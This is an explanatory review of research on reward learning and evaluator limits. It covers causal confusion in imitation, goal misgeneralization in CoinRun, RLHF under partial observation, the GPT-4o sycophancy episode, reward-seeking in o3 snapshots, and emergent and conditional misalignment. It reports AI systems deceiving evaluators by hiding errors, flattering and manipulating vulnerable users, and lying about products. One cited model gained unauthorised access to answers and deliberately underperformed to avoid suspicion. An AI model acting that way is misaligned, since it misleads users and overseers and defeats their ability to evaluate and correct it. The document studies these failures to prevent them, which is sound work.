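Hiding past observations from the model would block the shortcut, but it would also remove information about how fast things are moving. Wen and colleagues instead trained the model against a rival network, which was trained to recover the previous action from the model's internal summary of what it sees. The rival also receives the correct next action, so training pushes the model to remove only the information about the previous action that the next action doesn't already provide. This improved performance significantly and needed no new data, but a developer has to know in advance which shortcut to block.

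Some shortcuts are harder to foresee. In *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) found that models imitating a Pong player relied on the score displayed on the screen. These models played poorly, and covering the score after training didn't help. Models trained with the score covered played well whether or not it was visible.

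The researchers' general remedy is to hide random objects during training so that a model can't rely on any single one. In tests on 27 Atari games with the previous action shown on the screen, this raised the average score from 73.2% to 105.6%, on a scale where random play scores 0% and a human scores 100%.

### When the shortcut is the exact answer

These remedies have not eliminated the problem. In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (November 2026), Guo, Dong and colleagues called it a persistent hazard of imitation learning because each new instance has needed its own fix. They also mention a paper that rejects the causal explanation and attributes the problem to the change in what a model sees once its own actions affect its inputs. The dispute may matter little to a developer, because on either account the expert's recordings lack the situations in which the model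 fails.

Guo and colleagues leave large robot models unchanged and train a small add-on network to correct their actions. When the robot is about to make a mistake, a human operator takes over, and the add-on learns from the operator's actions. The training label is the operator's action minus the large model's output, and the robot later executes the large model's output plus the add-on's correction. It seems natural to give the add-on the large model's output as an input.

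Write a_b for the large model's action, a_h for the operator's and Δ for the correction. Training tries to make Δ equal to a_h − a_b. If the add-on can see a_b, it can produce

Δ = f − a_b

where f is its own guess at the operator's action. The robot then carries out a_b + f − a_b = f, and the training error is f − a_h. This is exactly the problem of learning the operator's actions from scratch. If the large model would move the gripper 10 millimetres and the operator moved it 12, the add-on doesn't have to learn that the large model falls 2 short. It can cancel the 10 and try to guess the 12 from the camera images, which is a much harder job for a small network.

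The equivalence holds for any training set, so recording more takeovers can't remove the shortcut. With enough recordings, the add-on might learn the whole task and perform well, but then the robot would no longer need the large model. The scheme was meant to improve a capable model with a few hours of human help.

In a small simulated test, a robot had to place a soft pad on a target. The large model succeeded in 57.5% of attempts by itself and in 40.0% with an add-on that received its intended action. When the add-on received only the size of the intended movement, success rose to 95.0%. The version that received the intended action still increased average coverage of the target, from 39.3% with the large model alone to 50.9%.

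Seeing its own output doesn't always mislead a model. Guo and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra, which they could prompt but not retrain. After each takeover, they added the model's last target to the prompt, along with the positions where the operator had taken over and handed back control. Its success rate at putting a mug in a microwave rose from 94.8% to 99.6%. Nobody was training it to predict a difference, so training didn't reward it for cancelling its own action.

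### Learning a reward from comparisons

A system can also learn what people want without copying their actions. A person looks at two recordings of a robot and picks the better one. A reward model learns to predict these choices, and the robot then searches for behaviour that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually assume that the choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(person prefers B to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

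Here r is the total reward of a recording. If B's reward is higher by 1, the person picks B 73% of the time.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this on simulated robots whose true reward they knew. A program used the true reward to make 52,326 comparisons for each task, so the labels contained no human error. The table compares robots trained on the learned reward with robots trained on the true one.

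| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the reward model gave a higher score to the robot trained on it than to the robot trained on the true reward, so the robots hadn't simply failed to find good behaviour. For reaching, the scores were 45.0 and 3.4.

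The true reward for reaching depends only on the arm's distance from the target and the effort it uses, but the reward model also received the arm's joint angles and speeds. In the recordings, faster movement happened to go with slightly higher reward. Suppose the reward model learns to add 0.1 for each unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings range from 0 to 2, this adds at most 0.2, which rarely changes how the recordings rank. But it adds 10 for an arm that spins at a speed of 100. The robot in the study did something similar, folding its arm and spinning very fast. Performance improved drastically when the researchers removed the irrelevant features, and fell almost in proportion to the number they left in.

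Removing features didn't fix the feeding robot, because its worst mistake involved a relevant feature. Nearly all the recordings showed the spoon approaching from in front of the patient. The reward model learned that moving further in that direction was always good, so the robot carried the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

Some features were essential. In another version of the feeding task, success dropped from 97.3% to 4.0% when the reward model had no information about what happened to the food. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The itch-scratching robot improved greatly once the reward model had a feature that recorded whether a proper scratch had occurred, even though this could in principle be inferred from the other features. A designer who knows what the true reward depends on can choose the features well, but people often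 use comparisons because they can't write the reward down.

Adding comparisons helped some tasks more than others. As Tien and colleagues went from 780 comparisons to 52,326, success rose from 5.7% to 60.3% in feeding but only from 4.0% to 10.0% in reaching, and scratching hardly improved. When they simulated a person who makes random mistakes, adding comparisons seemed to make the robot worse. In one case, a reward model with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse behaviour than one with 98.5%. Accuracy on recordings is weak evidence of how a reward model will score a spinning arm if no recording contains one.

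### The coin at the end of the level

*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this problem to CoinRun, a video game in which an agent can learn the wrong goal even though its reward is correct. The agent starts at the left of each level and dodges monsters to reach a coin. It earns 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 game levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent still dodged the monsters skilfully but usually ran past the coin to the end of the level. In training, heading right and heading for the coin had always earned the same reward.

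Such an agent still picks up some coins by accident, which can make it look better than it is. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent with the same training got the coin in 59.13% of levels where the coin had moved, compared with 55.50% for a program that moved and jumped to the right at random. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's score hardly changed.

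The size of the training set made little difference. Shah and colleagues trained an agent on levels from a pool of nearly 100 million, with the coin always at the end, and it still ignored the coin. When they instead placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to find it anywhere. Langosco and colleagues got a large improvement by placing the coin at random in just 2% of their levels (about 2,000), and randomizing more levels helped further.

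Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* why the variety of training data matters more than the amount. Suppose the right and wrong goals conflict in a share α of the training levels, and the reward for each level lies between 0 and 1. An agent with the wrong goal loses reward only in those levels, so its average reward is at most α below the best agent's. In practice, training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average, so if α ≤ ε, it can end with an agent that has the wrong goal.

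If 1% of levels are in conflict and training stops within 2% of the best, running to the right is good enough. A hundred million levels would include a million conflicting ones, but the average loss would still be at most 1%. More training can lower that 2% margin, ε, and longer training helped slightly in one of the team's experiments.

The share of unusual examples a model needs varies from task to task. Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was usually in one corner, it had to be elsewhere in about 10% of the levels before the mouse reliably looked for it. In another maze, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, moving it off the dish in about 1% of the levels was enough.

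A developer can also pick levels based on where the agent fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour levels with high regret, the gap between the best possible score and the agent's own. A mouse that runs to an empty corner has high regret, so these methods keep selecting levels with the cheese elsewhere. In the corner maze, all of them worked when only 1% of the original levels were informative.

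These methods can't pick a level that never appears, and they need a good estimate of the best possible score. In a harder maze with keys and chests, one method with poor estimates did worse than ordinary training. The reward must also be right in the rare levels, or replaying them would reinforce the wrong lesson.

Moving the coin gives the agent information about its target without changing the target. The reward was always for the coin, so an agent that already sought it would lose nothing when the coin moved.

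### What behaviour can't settle

CoinRun's designers knew they wanted the coin, but an AI that infers someone's wishes from their choices has nothing so definite to check against. In an example from Shah and colleagues, Alice teaches an assistant to book flights by showing it two of her past choices. Both times she chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. She dislikes stops most, but she also dislikes paying more and flying at night. The assistant finds a reward that explains both choices equally well, in which she hates stops and enjoys expensive night flights, so it books the worst flight available.

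One more choice, between two non-stop flights that differ only in price, would show that she prefers to pay less. A hundred more choices like the first two might show nothing new. Langosco and colleagues, following earlier work by Amin and Singh, distinguish this ambiguity, which new situations can resolve, from a harmless kind. For instance, doubling every reward changes no decision, so it doesn't matter that no choice could reveal it.

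Some ambiguity about what a person wants matters but cannot be resolved by experiment. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) treats behaviour as the result, p(R), of what a person wants, R, and how they choose, p. If Alice always picks the option with the highest R, her choices are identical to those of someone who wants the reverse, −R, and always picks the option with the lowest −R. They are also identical to those of someone who wants nothing and makes the same choices out of fixed habit. Because these explanations predict the same choice in every possible situation, observing more of Alice's choices could not show which one is right.

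The simplest explanation of Alice's behaviour isn't necessarily the true one. Reversing both what she wants and how she chooses hardly makes an explanation longer. The version with fixed habits may even be shorter than the truth, which has to describe her wishes and her mistakes separately. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake, and that behaviour alone can't supply it.

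Given such an assumption, some data narrow the possibilities more than others. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), Joar Skalse and colleagues compare kinds of data by which changes to a reward would leave each the same. If Alice never makes a mistake, each of her choices shows which flight she prefers but not by how much. If her choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula, their frequencies also show how much she prefers it. Picking one flight 73% of the time means a reward gap of 1, and 95% means a gap of about 3.

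The formula assumes that her mistakes are random and become rarer as the gap grows. If she often overlooks daytime flights because the website hides them, the formula will attribute the effect of the website's design to her preferences.

Modest assumptions may be enough to work out what people want. People do this all the time by assuming that others mostly try to get what they want, make more mistakes when tired or rushed, and later regret some of those mistakes. If Alice books a night flight after a long day and complains about it the next morning, hardly anyone would conclude that she wanted a bad night. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument is consistent with this, because it applies only to an observer who makes no such assumptions.

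The reply is convincing for flights because the assistant can ask Alice before it pays. It is weaker for a system that searches for behaviour nobody has judged. Tien and colleagues trained a reward model on tens of thousands of error-free comparisons, and the robot arm still learned to spin.

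## Does a better-informed evaluator produce a better-behaved model?

Chatbots learn from people's choices much as the robot arm does, but the people judging them often can't see everything that happened. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI takes a model already trained on a large body of text and teaches it to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models. Then it has the model write its own answers, scores them, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. In the standard version of this stage, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model that has learned to predict which of two answers an evaluator would pick.

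Giving the chatbot more information, such as access to a web search, helps it find answers that score well, while giving the evaluator more information can change which answers score well. Suppose a shopper asks whether a television has a feature that it lacks. One answer says it lacks the feature, and another falsely claims to the shopper that it has it. If evaluators who can't check pick the false answer 70% of the time, the reward model scores the false answer about 0.85 higher, and the chatbot learns to lie. If the evaluators have the manufacturer's specifications, they pick the true answer, and the same training method teaches the chatbot to tell the truth.

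A chatbot that earned top marks from the first evaluators would get lower marks from the second, so the specifications change its target. Whether the new target is good enough depends on what the evaluators still can't see.

### An evaluator who sees only the log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an AI agent when the evaluator sees only part of what it did. Let G(s) be the true total reward for a course of events s. The evaluator sees some observations O(s), forms a belief about what might have happened, and judges by the average reward under that belief:

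G_obs(s) = average of G over the events the evaluator considers possible after seeing O(s)

With unlimited comparisons, the reward model learns G_obs, apart from a constant that affects no decision. The agent therefore maximises J_obs, its average G_obs, when the developer wanted it to maximise J, its average G. Let E⁺ be the average amount by which the evaluator overestimates the agent, counting zero whenever they don't, and let E⁻ be the average underestimate. Then

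J_obs = J + E⁺ − E⁻

Lang and colleagues define two faults by comparing the trained agent with the best possible one. An agent shows deceptive inflation if its E⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so it looks better partly because the evaluator overrates it more. It shows overjustification if its E⁻ and J are both lower, so it corrects the evaluator's doubts but does the job worse. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who meets an adviser for an hour a week. The student could explain last week's work in 15 minutes but spends the whole hour on it, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

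By Theorem 4.5, if the observations contain no randomness and RLHF prefers an agent other than the truly best one, the preferred agent must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. It has a higher J_obs than the best agent but a lower J, so by the equation its E⁺ − E⁻ must be larger. This requires a higher E⁺ or a lower E⁻. A higher E⁺ together with the higher J_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower E⁻ together with the lower J is overjustification.

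In one example, an agent has installed a graphics driver and can try to install CUDA, a set of programming tools that needs the driver. The evaluator sees only a log. The agent can skip CUDA, install it normally, or install it with a command that suppresses error messages. Skipping is worth 0 and a visible failure is worth −5. A hidden failure is worth −6 because the evaluator dislikes hidden errors.

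After a hidden failure, the log looks the same as if the agent had skipped CUDA. An evaluator who considers the two equally likely rates that log at 0.5 × (−6) + 0.5 × 0 = −3, which is higher than the −5 for a visible failure. Suppressing errors doesn't change the log of a successful installation, so the agent learns to suppress them. If half of the installations fail, the evaluator overrates the agent by 3 on each failure, or 1.5 on average.

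Hiding errors stops improving the agent's score once the evaluator thinks there is more than a 5/6 chance that a silent log conceals a failure. But an evaluator who puts the chance at 90% rates every silent log at −5.4, including those from agents that sensibly skipped CUDA. If the installation has only a 10% chance of working, skipping it is best, yet the agent scores better by trying and visibly failing. A complete record of the agent's commands would remove both the incentive to hide errors and the penalty for skipping, since each log would then have only one explanation.

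### Allowing for what the evaluator missed

A developer who can't supply the missing information may still be able to correct for its absence. In another example, an agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a library for numerical work. A successful installation leaves no message unless the agent asks for a long log, and the evaluator finds long logs annoying. Suppose installation succeeds half the time, success is worth 5, failure is worth −1, and the long log reduces the value of a success by 1. The trusting evaluator in the table thinks there is a 90% chance that a silent log means success, and the suspicious one thinks the chance is 10%.

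| What the agent does | True value | Score from trusting evaluator | Score from suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips NumPy | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Installs it quietly | 2.0 | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Installs it with a long log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Neither evaluator gives the highest score to the quiet installation, which is the best choice. The trusting evaluator teaches the agent to skip the work, and the suspicious one teaches it to produce long logs.

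However, a developer who knows how much the evaluator trusts silent logs can calculate what success is worth. Other logs show that installing Python and then stopping is worth 0 in this example. If the evaluator rates a silent log at 4.5 and believes there is a 90% chance that it means success, success must be worth 4.5 / 0.9 = 5.

The same method fails for CUDA. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the evaluator's choices reveal only an average of the two outcomes' values. Suppose both outcomes are worth 10 and the evaluator considers them equally likely. The evaluator would make the same choices if a normal success were worth −90 and one with suppressed errors were worth 110, but an agent trained on those values would suppress errors. Comparing more logs cannot rule out those values.

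Theorem 5.2 covers both cases. Let B be the matrix that averages total rewards according to the evaluator's beliefs, and Γ the matrix that adds up the rewards of individual states into totals. Even when the developer knows B exactly, comparisons leave G uncertain by a constant and by any element of

ker B ∩ im Γ

These are the changes to the totals that some set of rewards for individual states could produce and that average to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every possible log. In the NumPy example, the only such change is zero.

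Lang and colleagues tested the correction in four small simulations in which standard RLHF chose the wrong action. Accounting for the evaluator's limited view led to the best action in three of them, though they attribute one success to luck because some ambiguity remained. They also prove that, without ambiguity, small mistakes about the evaluator's beliefs cause only small mistakes in the inferred reward. In practice, beliefs vary from person to person, and nobody forms an opinion about every detail of a computer's state. It may be more realistic to show evaluators everything in a few cases and combine those judgments with cheaper ones based on partial views.

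### Judging advice after the purchase

An evaluator who has just received advice usually can't know how it will turn out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether showing evaluators the consequences of advice before they judged it would produce better advice. The chatbots advised shoppers choosing between three products. The chatbot could see each product's features, but the shopper had to ask about them. Each shopper needed a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television.

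During training, a larger language model played the shopper. It questioned the chatbot, bought one product or none, and compared pairs of these conversations. For some chatbots, it compared them right after deciding what to buy, while for others it first saw a simulated outcome, such as whether the product met the shopper's requirement.

The researchers measured the shopper's actual benefit separately. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable one divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when the cheapest was $400 scored 0.8.

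When the evaluator judged immediately, its satisfaction rose throughout training while the shopper's actual benefit fell below zero. In one conversation, the chatbot trained this way claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. A chatbot trained with hindsight correctly replied that none of them did.

Liang and colleagues then tested one chatbot of each kind with 200 people across ten shopping scenarios, assigning each person to one chatbot. Participants rated the service after making their choice, and again after buyers had learned whether the product met their requirement.

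| Measure | Trained on immediate judgments | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, from 1 to 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit, from −1 to 1 | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings were almost identical, so a company that collected only those would have had no reason to prefer the honest chatbot.

Simulated outcomes can discourage lying even if they aren't very accurate. The simulator doesn't use the chatbot's claims to determine whether a television has 8K resolution, so exaggeration can raise the shopper's hopes but not improve the result. However, an inaccurate simulator could still teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong products.

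Training with hindsight also helped outside shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, it raised a model's average score from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate judgments resulted in a score of 0.43.

This is good evidence that better-informed judgments can correct a chatbot's behaviour. However, a language model made all the judgments used in training, and people only tried out the finished chatbots. Shopping is also an easy case, because a buyer soon finds out whether a television has the right resolution, whereas career advice may take years to judge. Even here, hindsight was incomplete, because participants who bought nothing received no further information and so wouldn't have discovered that a chatbot had talked them out of a suitable product.

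### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI added a different kind of feedback to its training for an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing it on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

The update made several changes, including an extra reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under an answer. Users know things a paid evaluator doesn't, such as what they meant to ask and whether the reply was useful to them. But people also tend to like being agreed with, and they click before they know whether the advice was good.

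According to OpenAI, the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Suppose the main signal gives a frank answer 8 and a flattering one 5, while users give them 5 and 9. If the main signal counts for 80% of the total, the frank answer wins by 7.4 to 5.8. If each counts for half, the flattering answer wins by 7 to 6.5, even though the individual scores are unchanged. As with other incomplete rewards, adding a term can draw effort away from something an existing term was protecting.

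The problem can't be attributed to the thumbs-up data alone. OpenAI had also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. The company called its explanation an early assessment and did not describe an experiment that separated the causes.

Several tests missed the problem. OpenAI's standard evaluations of the model's behaviour generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured flattery. A small group of users who tried the model also seemed to like it, judging by a comparison with other users. That comparison relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a fault in them. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because the other results were positive.

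Afterwards, OpenAI added tests for flattery to its release process and said it would block releases over behaviour problems even when the user comparisons looked good. It also promised to give more weight to its testers' impressions and to let volunteers try some models early. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That emphasis resembles the remedy Liang and colleagues tested, although a user who remains satisfied for months may still have received bad advice.

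### Users who are easy to manipulate

A model trained on user feedback can learn to treat users differently. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, and the models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive them. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable to these tactics, the models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else.

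Clues about who is vulnerable work like the home address in the hospital example. They are accurate, and they let the model exploit the gap between the label (approval) and the true outcome (the user's benefit) where that gap is largest.

This pattern is hard to detect. If a developer reads the conversations of 20 users chosen at random, there is a 67% chance that none of those users belongs to the vulnerable 2%. The pattern would also barely change an average across all users.

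Williams and Carroll also tried two safeguards. One mixed in further safety training, and the other used a language model as a judge to remove bad conversations from the training data. These helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the models learned subtler manipulation. Filtering can backfire because the judge removes only the manipulative conversations it recognises, and the ones it misses still earn approval. A better-informed judge would recognise more of them, but training would still favour whatever the judge missed.

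### Adding more cameras

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the non-profit Alignment Research Center, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) ask whether that process ever has to end. They imagine an AI system that predicts what cameras and other sensors will show, then picks actions whose predicted results look good to people. Some actions would look good only because they interfere with the cameras.

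Suppose the system guards a diamond, and one possible plan lets a thief take it and leaves a photograph of it in front of the camera. The internal state of the system's predictor may contain the information that the diamond will be gone, since that could affect what happens next. Developers would like to extract this information by training another network, the reporter, to use that internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People supply the correct answers for training.

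The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts two reporters that this training could produce. A direct translator answers based on what the predictor has inferred about the diamond, while a human simulator answers based on what a person looking at the camera images would believe. Their answers differ only when the images are misleading.

Suppose the training set has 10,000 scenes and the images mislead people in 100 of them. The human simulator matches all 10,000 of people's answers, but the direct translator matches only 9,900, because its correct answers differ from people's mistaken ones in the other 100. More cameras might reduce the misleading scenes to 10. The translator would then match 9,990 answers, but a simulator that predicts what people believe after looking at all the cameras would still match all 10,000. If the developers removed every scene that could have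 misled anyone, both reporters would match every answer, and the data couldn't determine which one training produces.

More cameras still make the vault safer, because a thief has to fool all of them. A later post from the Alignment Research Center discusses whether extra sensors or experiments, perhaps designed with an AI's help, would expose any tampering, and gives counterexamples that its author thinks would defeat this approach. A developer could keep one camera out of training and reserve it for checks, but this works only while the AI system's model of the vault doesn't include that camera.

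Changing how developers score the reporter has a similar problem. Since a human simulator gives the same answer whenever the images are the same, developers could favour reporters whose answers vary more. But a reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the images.

These worst-case arguments show that a reporter's high agreement with well-informed people can't by itself prove that the reporter is honest. They don't show that real networks become human simulators, and a direct translator might turn out to be easier to learn.

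### Models that aim at their evaluator

Experiments now provide some evidence that some models track what their evaluator wants. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its evaluator rewards. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model behaves just like one with the intended objective whenever the evaluator rewards what the developer wants.

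To separate the two, the researchers gave two copies of the same model opposite beliefs. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the evaluator rewards finishing a task and OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

The models were snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. This table shows how often each one broke its promise.

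| Snapshot | Believes evaluator rewards finishing | Believes evaluator rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Later snapshots were also more likely to follow the evaluator over users or developers in coding tasks about style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. Training made much less difference when the documents described a conflict between two other authorities. The researchers ran the same kind of test on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and on a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the evaluator's supposed preference was 33 percentage points for the original and 86 for the cheating version.

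Højmark and colleagues used documents instead of stating the preferences in a prompt because models can recognise a prompt as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to follow the users' preference because it expected graders to reward this. The researchers also cite an Anthropic report on its model Claude Mythos, which had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. The model deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

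The late snapshot was mostly honest when it believed that its evaluator rewarded honesty. A better evaluator could therefore greatly improve such a model's behaviour, as long as the model expects to be evaluated and is right about what earns a reward. But the result is no evidence that the model would stay honest without an evaluator, and a high score on a safety test would be only weak evidence.

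The effect may not be general. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after its reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a project for a training course and covered one family of models, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

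### Why more varied training may not help

Varied training fixed the agent that ran past the coin, but Højmark and colleagues doubt that it would fix reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what its evaluator wants earns a high reward in every new situation, so training never penalises it for having the wrong aim.

More varied training could even make reward-seeking more likely. *Physics of RL* explores this hypothesis with a simple mathematical model. Suppose a developer divides 10,000 rounds of training equally among different kinds of task. A habit that works on only one kind gets 1,000 rounds of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 rounds if there are 1,000. A strategy that works everywhere, such as working out what the evaluator wants, can get all 10,000 rounds in both cases, provided that what the AI learns on one task carries over to the others. In the mathematical model,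 reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if the training is varied enough.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues generalise such arguments in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on real language models. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

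A trait can also spread without earning anything itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to study evolution:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z)

Here z measures how strongly an answer shows the trait, and w is the factor by which training multiplies that answer's probability. If half of a model's answers are flattering, and training multiplies the probability of flattering answers by 1.1 and of the others by 0.9, the covariance is 0.05 and the flattering share rises from 50% to 55%. The share rises by the same amount whether the evaluator rewards flattery itself or the flattering answers happen to be better in other ways. In a simulation where the reward depended only on the quality of an action, an unrewarded trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when the correlation was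 negative.

An evaluator who can recognise a trait can penalise it, and so reverse the sign of the covariance between the trait and reward. This works for flattery, which is visible in the answer, but not for reward-seeking that produces the same answers as good intentions, because the evaluator has nothing to penalise.

Developers can't avoid the problem by keeping training narrow, since an agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end also learns the wrong goal. The prediction also assumes a fixed amount of computing, and a developer who adds computing along with new tasks trains the task-specific habits more. More varied tasks can't separate the evaluator's judgment from the developer's intention if every task rewards both.

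## Do good examples and added instructions remove bad behaviour or confine it?

Bad examples, like faulty rewards, can cause bad behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that already behaved well, including GPT-4o, and trained them further on coding tasks. In every example, the assistant wrote code with security flaws that the user hadn't asked for, and gave no warning. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to praise Nazis, lie about facts and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Betley's team called this emergent misalignment, meaning broad bad behaviour after training on a narrow set of bad examples.

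*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on that experiment, notes that two similar datasets did no such damage. One contained secure code, and the other contained insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. Betley's team suspected that the difference lay in what the examples implied about the assistant, which seems malicious when it plants flaws in a stranger's program but helpful when it supplies them to a teacher.

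Developers can't always identify and delete the bad examples in their training data, and those examples may also teach something useful, so developers try to outweigh or explain them instead. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tested three such remedies: mixing in good examples, training on good examples afterwards, and adding text that makes the bad behaviour look acceptable. They asked each model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, and used other models to judge 100 answers to each question. They then repeated the questions in a form that resembled the bad training data.

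### Mixing in good examples

For the first remedy, the researchers mixed the insecure code with ordinary, helpful chats in different proportions. In the second round of questions, they told the models to answer in a code-like format. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

| Share of insecure code in training | Form of the questions | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any share up to 90% | Ordinary | Below 0.4% | Below 2.1% |
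| 20% | Code-like | 22.3% | 31.2% |
| 90% | Code-like | 25.0% | 43.3% |

The models seemed safe on ordinary questions, even when only a tenth of the data was harmless chat. But the bad behaviour returned when prompts used the code-like format, and it included harmful advice and extreme opinions on subjects unrelated to code. Cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% lowered GPT-4o's rate of bad behaviour in that format by less than 3 percentage points, and some misalignment remained even when the share was 5%. Dubiński and colleagues call this conditional misalignment, meaning bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt resembles the context of the bad training examples.

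A mixture like this rewards a model for telling the two contexts apart. If 20% of the examples are insecure code, a model that always misbehaves fits 20% of them, one that always behaves well fits 80%, and one that misbehaves only around code fits them all. If all the examples are insecure code, misbehaving everywhere fits as well as misbehaving only around code. Betley's GPT-4o models showed signs of both habits, giving misaligned answers about 20% of the time in general and 65% of the time when the prompts evoked coding. Adding chats discourages misbehaviour elsewhere but not around code, much as extra CoinRun levels with the coin in its usual place didn't teach the agent to look for it.

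Good answers in a code-like format might help more, but a developer would have to know that the format matters to write them. The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, 20% for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest for harmless dishes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions and did as well as before on a test of truthfulness. When the researchers reworded three of the questions to involve the sea, seafood or fishing, 1.4% to 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. An evaluator who hadn't seen the recipes would have little reason to ask about fish.

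### Training on good examples afterwards

The order of training matters a lot. When the researchers trained GPT-4o first on insecure code alone and then on 10,000 helpful chats, misalignment almost disappeared on ordinary questions and fell to 0.41% in the code-like format. That is about 10 bad answers in 2,400 (three trained models each answered eight questions 100 times).

This result is much better than the one from mixing, although the two tests used different amounts of data. One plausible reason is that nothing in the second stage of training rewards the model for keeping the bad behaviour. The rate is still about ten times that on ordinary questions, and the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers in either format. At that rate, a million such prompts would produce about 4,000 misaligned answers.

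Later safety training can leave much of a model's bad behaviour in place. In 2025 Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that had learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments and had become broadly misaligned as a result. According to Dubiński and colleagues, safety training on chats then removed the misalignment on tests that resembled chats, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model carried out tasks as an agent.

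### Asking for the bad behaviour

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, is the least obvious. A developer takes training examples that contain bad behaviour and adds an instruction asking for that behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) discovered that they were testing this idea at the same time, and published papers under the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*.

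Suppose a user in a training example asks for a working program, and the assistant writes one that passes only the test in the prompt. This answer is wrong, but it becomes right if the developer changes the request to ask for a program that passes only that test. Changing the request to fit the faulty answer takes far less work than writing better answers.

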